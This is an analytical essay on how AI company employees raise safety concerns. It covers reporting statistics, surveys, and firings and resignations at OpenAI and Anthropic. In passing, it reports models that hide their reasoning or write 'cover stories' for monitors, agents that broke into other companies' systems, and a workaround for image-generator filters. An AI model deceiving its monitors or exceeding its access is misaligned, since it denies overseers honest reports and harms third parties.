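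Both explanations probably contain some truth. Either way, a company has no reason to be proud of a low count. In an account published by NAVEX Global (2018), the two professors recall that many executive teams had a "goal" of zero reports. They point out that a company can easily reach it by not telling staff that the system exists. The account also cites a 2014 survey in which nearly 30% of managers said their company actively discouraged whistleblowing. NAVEX sells reporting systems, so it has an interest in the view that more reports are better.

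This evidence is only modestly encouraging for the engineer. Lawsuits and fines mostly follow broken rules, so an early warning about a lawful risk might prevent a great deal of harm without affecting either. Reports like hers are also rare. NAVEX's *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* (2026) covers 2.37 million reports that 4,052 organisations received in 2025. Product quality and safety accounted for 0.69% of them, and data privacy, which might include her report of exposed folders, accounted for 5.3%.

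The typical organisation in NAVEX's data received 1.65 reports a year for every 100 employees. At that rate, a team of six would file about one report every ten years. The typical report arrived eight days after the incident it described, and by then the engineer's agent would already have been released to customers.

### Engineers who can see a problem but can't fix it

Software engineers are well paid and in demand, so they should find it easier than most people to object. For *It's about power* (2023), Widder, Zhen and colleagues surveyed 115 people who build software and interviewed 21 of them about ethical concerns they had at work. The most common concerns were about military uses (17 people), privacy (14), advertising (13) and surveillance (11).

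Widder and colleagues sorted the concerns by how much of the business they called into question. The smallest were about bugs, followed by requested features, whole products, and finally the company's purpose. Small concerns were easier to resolve. One engineer reported a fault in safety simulations for construction cranes just after several widely publicised crane accidents. His colleagues were nervous, so they investigated at once and traced the fault to a data entry error.

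Managers and clients sometimes rejected even small fixes, though. Another engineer was asked to add location tracking to a work app that most staff had installed on their own phones. He proposed switching the tracking off whenever staff left the work site. His manager agreed that the company shouldn't follow people around, but said the change was too much work. The engineer who had reported the crane fault also warned that rounding map coordinates could cause people to be wrongly denied flood insurance, and suggested flagging borderline cases for a second look. The client told him she didn't care, and his manager threatened to fire him.

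Both engineers easily found somebody to tell, but in two of the three cases they couldn't get anyone to spend time on a fix. The engineer with the folders has found a bug, which helps her, but her fix would take three weeks and nobody has had an accident yet.

A friendly workplace did not always make it easier to raise concerns. Some interviewees said that trust and easy access to executives helped, while others found it harder to object because the boss was friendly. One interviewee found it easier when working remotely because he cared less what his manager thought of him.

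Money and immigration status mattered too. People with savings or no dependents felt freer to act. One interviewee explained that Indian engineers on US work visas often have very little time to find another job before they must leave the country, so they take whatever is available. Even a very good reporting policy won't change the visa terms of the many people AI companies employ from abroad.

Some people protested in secret. One deliberately built a poor version of a tool for getting past spam filters, and another pretended to have finished a task. Secret protest may ease someone's conscience, but the company learns nothing about the danger and may give the work to somebody else.

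The study can't show how common any of this is, because participants volunteered and many came through forums about software or ethics. Only one interviewee worked for a big technology company at the time, and he didn't discuss concerns there. Staff at OpenAI or Anthropic may have more leverage or more to lose than contractors do.

More than half of the developers in a larger survey had felt regret about the social impact of a project at their current company, according to IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026). Researchers from the University of Oslo and the Peace Research Institute Oslo used responses from 421 developers, collected in 2024. The article adds that most engineers admit they would turn a blind eye if their work put them in a compromising position. However, developers can regret a project without having seen a danger and kept quiet about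 it, and what people say they would do only roughly predicts what they do.

### What AI insiders know about their own channels

AI companies don't publish figures on how often staff use their internal channels, so few outsiders know. By contrast, 54% of the 70 Dutch companies in a 2024 study that AIWI cites published statistics on whistleblowing cases.

AIWI interviewed current and former employees and contractors of leading AI companies, and reports that a large share didn't know about their company's internal system or didn't understand it. Its research also suggests that staff suspect a report would achieve nothing or make their working lives harder. One respondent to its anonymous survey said it "feels uncomfortable to inquire about [the procedures] directly". Another expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". Milliken and colleagues heard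 much the same from their MBA students.

According to at least one former insider, managers automatically learned when someone took part in training on the company's whistleblowing process. If that is right, employees who only wanted to learn how the process worked drew their managers' attention by taking the training. A company could avoid this by training everyone at the same time.

This evidence is suggestive at best. AIWI gives no number of interviews, no percentages and no breakdown by company. It supports whistleblowers and was campaigning for the companies to publish their policies, so the people who talked to it were probably more worried than their colleagues. It gathered the evidence before OpenAI expanded its policy and Anthropic published its own, so more staff may know the rules now.

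AIWI has since designed a fuller survey with Coventry University, open to staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. AIWI says the survey covers what concerns people might raise, what stops them, how their company evaluates concerns and which channels exist. The survey doesn't record IP addresses, and people can skip any question, including the one about where they work. It includes questions that only insiders at these companies should be able to answer, to catch impostors. AIWI plans to publish a report but won't compare companies.

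The survey design will do more to protect respondents than to produce accurate results. People who feel strongly are more likely to answer, and if many leave out their employer, a terrible channel at one company could go unnoticed in the average. The companies could get much better figures by hiring an outside firm to survey all their staff. The firm could ask each person where they would take a concern about a lawful risk, whether they had ever had one, and whether they had told anybody.

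### Concerns that everyone discusses

On 24 November 2026, Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *AI employees sound alarm* that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful unreleased models. She drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates. People at both companies were arguing about whether to keep future models for internal use only, and whether to train new ones at all.

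Sources described models that hide their reasoning or write a "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Researchers and employees said they feared executives would put profits ahead of safety, and several thought executives no longer understood how serious the risks were.

OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and added that the company's responsibility starts in training. The spokesperson said Anthropic might slow down or hold back even when that was costly, and that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to allow for more security work.

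Two dozen sources can't show what share of staff hold these views, and some of the sources were outside the companies. Mills doesn't say whether any of them had used a formal channel. But the report suggests that silence isn't the main problem. Employees were debating the danger openly, and the leaders of both companies had spoken publicly about similar risks, yet people still felt they had to tell a reporter.

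The sources may have concluded that more internal discussion wouldn't change the decision. Widder and colleagues found that engineers had the most trouble resolving concerns that question why a company exists, and a proposal to stop training new models is that kind of concern. The formal channels don't suit it either. OpenAI's Compliance team could find that the right people were already well informed, and Anthropic's officer could find that nobody had broken the safety framework. Some sources may also have been trying to win an internal argument by bringing in the public. Staff do this in many industries, and it doesn't prove that the channels had failed.

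AIWI's *What Happens When AI Insiders Speak Up?* found the same pattern over a longer period, listing 16 cases from the year to February 2026 in which insiders at AI and technology companies took concerns to journalists anonymously. Six involved OpenAI and five involved xAI. One was about OpenAI cutting the time for safety tests of its flagship models from months to days. AIWI judges that in every case the internal channel was inadequate, didn't exist for that kind of concern, or was itself part of the complaint.

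AIWI also studied six people who went public under their own names, all of whom had first tried to raise the matter internally. It worked from public information and didn't ask the companies for their side. Concerns that a company addresses internally rarely make the news, so these cases can show how channels fail but not how often.

### What anonymity can and can't do

Organisations usually address employees' fear of reporting by letting them report anonymously. At the typical organisation in NAVEX's data, 55% of the reports received in 2025 were anonymous. Anonymity directly addresses the fears that Milliken and colleagues recorded, because nobody can call someone a troublemaker without knowing who she is, but it doesn't help people who think that reporting is pointless.

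Anonymous reporting works best when many people could have written the report. Hundreds of employees might know that a sales director falsifies his expenses. But if only one engineer has read the logs suggesting that an AI agent shares files it shouldn't, her report would identify her. She could make it harder to trace by leaving out the number of runs, the dates and the agent's name, but then Compliance would learn only that some product might share files it shouldn't.

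A company can also try to find out who raised a concern. AIWI's collection includes a February 2026 report that OpenAI's security staff had built a version of ChatGPT with access to internal messages, email and documents, and used it to compare news stories containing leaks with those records and work out which employees had seen the information. The tool was for finding people who talked to the press, not people who used the Integrity Line, but employees who know about the tool may fear that it could be used for both.

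Anonymous reports are harder to investigate because investigators often can't ask follow-up questions. Most modern systems let anonymous reporters log back in to read messages and reply, but at the typical organisation, reporters did so even once for only 31% of anonymous reports. Investigators at the typical organisation confirmed 34% of anonymous reports, at least in part, and 50% of named ones. Those figures exclude reports with too little information to judge, and if more of those are anonymous, the true gap is wider.

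Anonymity may not cause all of the difference, since people with weaker evidence may prefer to withhold their names. Reports made through a website are more often anonymous than those made by phone (71% versus 50%), yet investigators confirm a larger share of them (39% versus 33%), perhaps because people give more detail when they write. The confirmation rate is highest, at 60%, for reports made in other ways, generally in person.

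Of the reports about privacy problems, only 8% were anonymous, and investigators confirmed 74%. Many were probably about routine mistakes, such as an email sent to the wrong customer, that did not stop a product launch. Still, the low share of anonymous reports suggests that most people will give their names when a company treats a type of report as ordinary.

An anonymous report would also be a poor record of the engineer's warning unless she kept proof that she sent it, and she couldn't easily argue her case in the launch review without identifying herself. Anonymity offers her little protection and makes the report less likely to succeed, so she would probably do better to give her name to someone outside her chain of command and ask that person to keep it confidential.

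In NASA's reporting system, an outside contractor removed the names from reports. A similar system at an AI company would need an intermediary with enough engineering knowledge to question an employee properly and judge which details would identify her. The intermediary could then ask several teams for their trial-run logs at once, so that the request to her team wouldn't point to her.

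## What happens after a concern is raised

Suppose the engineer gives her logs to an intermediary, and the launch reviewers read them and write back. She now cares whether the company changes the agent and whether her position there is as good a year later. Either could easily happen without the other. The company might delay the launch but quietly give her next project to someone else, or it might thank her and launch the agent on time without changing it.

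In most of the AI cases that outsiders can examine, somebody lost a job or gave up on the company, so these cases are a poor guide to how often reporting goes well. They are more useful for learning what the employee and the company disagree about afterwards.

### A memo to OpenAI's board

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which sought ways to control AI systems much smarter than people. In June 2024 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had written an internal memo calling the company's security far too weak to stop a foreign government from stealing its most important secrets. By his account, he first showed the memo to colleagues and a couple of senior leaders, who mostly found it helpful. After a serious security incident, he also sent it to a couple of board members. He said that this angered the company's leaders and that HR gave him a formal warning.

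OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, in April 2024. The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* cites a report that the company accused both of leaking confidential information. According to Silicon UK, OpenAI dismissed them after an internal investigation, and it wasn't clear what they had allegedly leaked.

Aschenbrenner later said that his "leak" was a document about future safety measures. He said he had removed anything sensitive and sent it to three outside researchers for comments, which he described as normal practice at OpenAI. He also said the company told him that the security memo was a major reason it fired him instead of warning him again. OpenAI told The New York Times that the concerns he raised hadn't led to his departure, and it disagreed with his description of its security.

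Both accounts could be partly true. He may have sent out something he shouldn't have, and leaders already annoyed about the memo may have been quicker to investigate him. To separate the two, one would need to know how OpenAI treated researchers who shared similar documents but never wrote to the board.

It's also unclear whether the memo changed anything. Two months after the firing, OpenAI appointed Paul Nakasone, a former head of the US National Security Agency, to its board. That suggests the directors took security seriously, but nobody has shown that Aschenbrenner's memo influenced the appointment.

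### Microsoft's image generator

Shane Jones, a software engineering manager at Microsoft, kept his job and saw at least some changes to the product he raised concerns about. In December 2023, he found what he believed was a way around the safeguards in DALL-E 3, an OpenAI image generator that Microsoft used in its product Copilot Designer. He didn't work on Copilot Designer and was testing it in his spare time.

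He reported the problem inside Microsoft, which referred him to OpenAI. When, by his account, OpenAI didn't reply, he published an open letter on LinkedIn asking its board to withdraw the model. Microsoft's lawyers told him to take the letter down, and he did. In January 2024 he wrote to members of Congress and to Washington state's attorney general. In March he wrote to the Federal Trade Commission and to Microsoft's board. He told them that Copilot Designer made violent and sexualised pictures in response to fairly innocent prompts, and that Microsoft had refused to withdraw it or warn parents about it.

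Microsoft replied that it had investigated Jones's original report and that his technique didn't get past the filters in its image products. But within days of CNBC publishing his complaints in March, the company blocked several of the prompts he had cited. The product stayed on sale, and CNBC could still generate violent pictures with other prompts. Jones was still working at Microsoft when he wrote to the FTC.

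He had complained internally for three months, and the visible fix came within days of the press coverage. Microsoft may have been working on the filters anyway, so the timing doesn't prove that the coverage caused the fix. Because Microsoft sold the product and OpenAI made the model, each had some reason to see the problem as the other's, and no single company's policy can solve that. The engineer would have the same trouble if her agent ran on another company's model and the fault lay somewhere between the two.

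### The executive who opposed adult mode

In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive who had opposed "adult mode", a planned feature that would let ChatGPT produce sexual content for adults, and had raised concerns about child safety. Sayidali and colleagues write that the dismissal came within weeks of her objection. OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised, and that she was dismissed for sexual discrimination against a male employee. She denies the allegation.

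The timing is weaker evidence of retaliation than it seems, because part of a safety executive's job is to object to launches. If she objected to something every month, any dismissal for any reason would come within weeks of an objection. However, a company that wanted to punish someone for opposing a product would be unlikely to give that as the reason.

Better evidence would include the date of the discrimination complaint, whether the people who decided on the dismissal were also responsible for adult mode, and how OpenAI had handled similar complaints about people who hadn't opposed a launch. These records are normally confidential, partly to protect the person who complained. Whichever side is telling the truth, remaining staff will notice that almost nobody could prove such a dismissal was retaliation, as Sayidali and colleagues point out.

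OpenAI planned to release adult mode in December 2025 but postponed it until 2026. It announced the delay before the dismissal, and no public evidence connects the delay to her objection.

### Korbak, Wang and Balesni

The most disputed case began in the week of 1 October 2026, when The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. All three worked on safety, and they described their roles in a letter to the company's oversight bodies.

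Korbak studied chain-of-thought monitorability, which is whether people can track what a model is doing by reading the reasoning it writes before answering. He had co-written OpenAI's safety strategy and was METR's technical contact during the investigation of the Hugging Face breach. Balesni had helped found Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour. At OpenAI he worked on similar tests, took part in the Hugging Face investigation, and led an effort to get several AI companies to commit to keeping their models monitorable. Wang had led a team at the UK's AI Security Institute and then helped run OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. She also coined the term "pacing" for slowing AI development so that safety work can catch up, and 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition that used it.

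OpenAI first said that the three had mishandled sensitive information outside its procedures. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) summarises early reports that they had allegedly given confidential information to an outside AI safety organisation, some of it about the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. OpenAI didn't name the organisation.

On 9 October, OpenAI said it had fired the three researchers after "a thorough investigation" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). OpenAI told Huo that all three had broken its policies more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. The company described a pattern of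 misconduct but didn't disclose the specific reasons (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026).

Korbak says OpenAI's head of safety called him into a meeting and told him the company no longer trusted him. A security guard then took his badge and walked him out. He says the only reason he was given was how he had communicated with METR, with no details of what he had said or when, and nothing in writing. He replied in public that "talking to METR was my job". In the letter, he and his colleagues say OpenAI had never handled an investigation like this before and was writing its rules as it went along. They say he made every effort to follow the rules in place at the time.

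Balesni says OpenAI told him on his exit call that he had been talking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked the company's intellectual property, which he denies. According to the letter, board members and top executives knew about his work with other companies, he checked in with his managers throughout, and he removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. He believes that OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

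Wang says OpenAI gave her a different reason, that she had accessed an executive's email. She says she had been given access for recruiting and asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, but the department failed to do so. By her account, the executive's messages and her own arrived in one inbox, and she opened a sensitive one by accident. She says she told the executive within minutes and asked IT again to remove her access.

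Korbak and colleagues also deny being the source for an article in The Information about new model designs that would be harder to monitor. They say the article damaged their efforts to limit such designs. They had heard a rumour that they were suspected of sharing a board-level memo, but say OpenAI never asked them about it.

The two sides disagree less about what happened than the headlines suggest. Both say that OpenAI's stated reasons concerned how the three researchers handled information. They disagree about whether the rules at the time allowed what the researchers did, and about why the company reacted as it did. To judge this, an outsider would need to see the policies as they stood in August and September, the messages to METR, and any permission managers gave. OpenAI has most of this material and may have good reasons not to publish it. The researchers can't easily publish what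 they have either, because showing that a message was harmless could mean disclosing confidential information.

They addressed their letter to the board's Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to bring in outside assessors, to stop making models harder to monitor, and to affirm that staff may raise concerns both inside and outside the company. They also wanted clear rules on how employees may work with outside safety organisations, "so that no one has to guess", but they didn't ask for their jobs back.

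OpenAI said it agreed with these recommendations. Huo quotes an internal memo in which an unnamed research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns". The company and the people it fired publicly supported the same policy but disagreed about whether OpenAI had followed it.

The researchers' most concrete fear was that OpenAI would use the firings as an excuse to end its work with METR. That hasn't happened. In November, OpenAI announced METR as one of its embedded assessors. Members of Congress are still pressing the company. Representative Greg Casar called the firings outrageous within days, and at the end of October twenty House Democrats wrote to Sam Altman. They asked him to protect whistleblowers and to keep the company's model pause in place until there is independent oversight (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*).

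The law would probably do little to help the three employees OpenAI fired, since California's whistleblower protections don't cover reports to private organisations. Nolan quotes Charlie Bullock of LawAI, who thinks the protections probably shouldn't cover such reports. Bullock adds that this doesn't settle whether OpenAI was right to fire anyone, and he withheld judgement until more facts came out.

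Their colleagues will draw conclusions in the meantime. If OpenAI's account is right, three people broke clear rules, but the rest of the staff can't see which rules or how. If Wang's account is right, she reported her own mistake within minutes and lost her job over it, which would teach people not to report an email they opened by accident. Her former colleagues can't tell which account is right, so a nervous one may assume she was fired for reporting her mistake.

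Aschenbrenner's dispute with OpenAI two and a half years earlier was very similar. He too had sent outside researchers a document that he believed he had cleared of sensitive information, and he thought sharing it was normal. A written list of what staff may share, with whom, and who has to approve it would have helped the company as much as the researchers.

### People who resign

On 8 September 2026, researcher Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had quit Anthropic. He wrote that AI companies were "gambling with our lives" by racing to build systems that improve themselves. KSL's *'Gambling with our lives'*, which carries a CNN report, describes him as relatively junior. His post spread widely after Evan Hubinger, a more senior Anthropic researcher, replied that he was right. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone in the next decade at under 10% and said Anthropic had no plan for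 controlling superintelligence. He later added that, according to Anthropic's Risk Report, present systems had little chance of gaining that kind of power.

Anthropic responded that it had always been open about the risks and had built its models with some of the industry's strongest safeguards. It didn't dispute Coxon's factual claims, and it had little to deny, since its chief executive has given similar warnings.

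KSL doesn't say whether Coxon raised his concerns inside Anthropic before he left, and The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026), which covers what he did next, doesn't either. His resignation therefore doesn't show that Anthropic's internal channel failed, because he may never have used it. He could have argued with colleagues for months, or decided that raising his concerns was pointless. If he had filed a report, the officer who received it would have looked for a breach of the safety framework, but Coxon was objecting to the AI race as a whole.

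He left by choice, so the usual question about retaliation doesn't arise. The speaker of New York's city council invited him to testify on 5 October at a hearing that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had also agreed to attend. One bill before the council would give whistleblowers who report a violation by an AI company a share of any fines the city recovers. This might encourage someone who had seen a company break the law to report it, but it would not help Coxon or the engineer, because neither was reporting a violation.

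The effect of his resignation on the companies is harder to determine. Four days later, Altman promised to give outside evaluators more access, but Huo describes this as a response to safety concerns in general, after a summer in which OpenAI's agents had broken into other companies' systems. Anthropic had already made a similar promise.

Tom Cunningham, an economics researcher, left OpenAI in 2025 after accusing the company of holding back research that made AI look bad. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*, the chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, then wrote to staff that OpenAI shouldn't avoid hard subjects, but that it also puts AI into the world, so people expect it to "take agency for the outcomes". OpenAI denied suppressing research and said it had expanded its economics work. Staff who agreed with Cunningham could read Kwon's message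 as an invitation to work on solutions or as a polite explanation of why some findings would not be published.

### Concerns that led to changes

Some concerns lead to changes. OpenAI dropped its threat to take back departing employees' equity, and it changed its launch process after overruling its testers on GPT-4o. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that the company had delayed the early training of a model for security reasons. But both OpenAI changes followed public embarrassment, and nobody has said whether Anthropic's delay began with an employee's concern.

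Anthropic has been the most open about breaches of its own rules. In its October 2024 review of its first year under the Responsible Scaling Policy, it reported that it had finished tests three days late and that staff had been unsure where to record changes to some provisional tests. In other tests, its models might have performed slightly better if it had used standard techniques, such as letting them reason step by step or taking the best of several answers.

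The last item matters most, because a company that tests a model without full effort will underestimate what it can do and could release a dangerous model that passed its tests. Anthropic judged that its models were far enough from the danger thresholds for the difference not to matter. It responded by making the rules more flexible and improving how it tracks compliance.

This is a real admission, but outsiders can learn little from it about the reporting channel. Anthropic found the lapses in its own review and didn't say that any employee had reported one. They were also easy to admit, since the company judged that none had created more than minimal risk. An account of an employee who reported a serious breach, delayed a release and was promoted the following year would be much stronger evidence, but no AI company has published one.

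The number of breaches that Anthropic's staff have reported isn't public, although AIWI notes that the company has informally told METR something about how much staff use the channel.

METR's better-known reviews of Anthropic's work don't fill this gap. METR reviewed one of Anthropic's sabotage risk reports in October 2025 and another in March 2026. Those reports assess the danger that a model will secretly work against the people who use or develop it, so a reviewer could fully agree with one without learning that an employee's complaint had led to no action.

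In October 2025, METR published a summary of the advice it had given OpenAI on testing gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download, and what OpenAI did in response. A company could do the same for employees' concerns, leaving out names and technical secrets. Each entry would need only a few lines to explain what the employee was worried about, what the company decided and what it changed. Even a company that rejected most of the concerns would look more trustworthy if it gave its reasons.

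### Why successes stay private

If the engineer's concern were handled as well as possible, the public would probably never hear about it. The reviewers would read her logs, switch off file sharing for three weeks and add a test. Customers would lose nothing, so they would not complain, and the change would look like ordinary engineering in the release notes. She would have no reason to call a reporter, and her company would not want to tell customers that it had nearly published their salary lists.

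In 1978 William LeMessurier, the structural engineer of the new 59-storey Citicorp tower in New York, rechecked his design and found that a strong enough storm could bring the building down. Winds striking the corners strained the frame more than he had allowed for, and the builders had bolted joints that he had expected them to weld. He later said he had considered keeping quiet, but he told the owners, and crews worked at night to weld steel plates over the joints. The public learned about the problem only in 1995, from an article in The New Yorker.

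LeMessurier was in much the same position as the engineer. It was his project, almost nobody else could have found the fault, and he expected to lose his reputation by admitting it. His concern led to a fix, and his career survived. But the case was kept secret for 17 years, so anyone collecting examples of engineers who had reported faults in their own work during that time would have missed him. Some engineers have since criticised the secrecy because people who lived and worked near the tower did not know they were in danger.

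Failures reach the public much more easily than successes. Suppose a company receives 100 serious concerns in a year, handles 90 well and mishandles 10, and three of the ten people it let down talk to a journalist. The public will hear of three cases, all failures. If the company had mishandled 50 and the same share had talked, the public would hear of 15, also all failures. A reader who didn't know the total number of concerns couldn't tell from these cases whether the company had handled 90% of them well or only half.

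People who leave on bad terms are also more likely to give a full account, because they have less to lose. An employee who stayed after the company fixed the problem may be bound by confidentiality, or may not want colleagues to know who delayed their launch. Companies, by contrast, will choose examples that flatter them. The dismissals and resignations at OpenAI and Anthropic are evidence that reporting can go badly and that the result can be impossible to judge from outside, but they can't show that reporting usually goes badly.

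### Is it safer to go outside?

Two figures that AIWI cites in its account of Anthropic's policy make internal reporting look dangerous. In 2021, 75% of the people who succeeded under the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) whistleblower programme had reported internally first. But people who had reported internally first also made up 95% of the retaliation cases the SEC had documented. AIWI says the second figure led the National Whistleblower Center to warn about internal channels.

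If both figures described the same group of 1,000 whistleblowers, 750 would have gone to their company first and 250 straight to the SEC. If 100 of them had suffered retaliation, 95 would be among the 750 (12.7%) and 5 among the 250 (2%). People who reported internally first would have faced about 6.3 times the risk of retaliation.

The figures almost certainly describe different groups. The 75% comes from the SEC's 2021 annual report and covers current and former employees who received awards. An award normally requires original information that leads to penalties of more than $1 million. The 75% also includes people who never reported internally but understood that a supervisor or compliance officer already knew about the problem. Employees whose company fixed the problem had little reason to go to the SEC, so the figure leaves them out.

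The 95% figure is harder to trace. AIWI attributes it to the SEC but doesn't give the number of cases, the years they cover or how the SEC came to document them. If there were only 20 cases, 95% would mean 19 of them, and having 18 instead of 19 would cut the apparent risk from 6.3 times to 3 times.

The comparison needs a different number, the share of everyone who reports a problem who does so internally first. This is probably well above 75%. In a 2011 survey of American workers by the Ethics Resource Center, a nonprofit, only about 2% of those who had reported misconduct had gone solely to someone outside the company. The apparent risk falls quickly as the share who start inside rises, even if the 95% is exactly right:

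| Share of all reporters who go inside first | Risk of retaliation for them, compared with going straight outside |
|---|---|
| 75% | 6.3 times as high |
| 90% | 2.1 times as high |
| 95% | The same |
| 98% | 0.4 times as high |

If 95% of all reporters start inside the company and both routes are equally dangerous, those reporters should make up 95% of retaliation cases. If 98% start inside, a 95% share of retaliation cases would suggest that starting inside is safer. The two published numbers therefore can't establish even which route carries more risk.

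Reporting outside the company could still be safer, because a manager can't punish someone for a report he doesn't know about. The SEC keeps tips confidential and accepts anonymous ones through a lawyer, while somebody who objects at a launch meeting has no such protection. But many of the people who "reported internally first" later went to the SEC, so some of the retaliation against them may have followed the SEC report. The *Digital Realty* ruling also changed who can claim Dodd-Frank's protection, so retaliation cases from before and after 2018 may not be comparable.

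Neither figure measures the chance of suffering any retaliation. Results differ widely when workers are asked about this directly. The Ethics & Compliance Initiative (formerly the Ethics Resource Center) found that 44% of American workers who had reported misconduct said in 2017 that they had suffered retaliation, compared with 79% in 2020. Retaliation is unlikely to have increased that much in three years, so some of the rise may come from changes in the survey or in what people count as retaliation. Retaliation is also hard to identify, because employees and researchers can't always tell why someone missed a promotion.

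An AI company could measure how employees fare after raising a concern much better than any outsider could. It could match each employee who had raised a serious concern, by whatever route, with a colleague in a similar job who hadn't, then compare the two groups' pay, promotions, performance reviews and departures after a year. An outside firm could do the matching so that managers never saw the list. With only a handful of reports a year, one company would need several years to learn much, but a few companies could pool their results. They could also record what happened to each project, so that an engineer deciding whether to raise a concern would know how often earlier reports had led to a fix and how the people who made them had fared.
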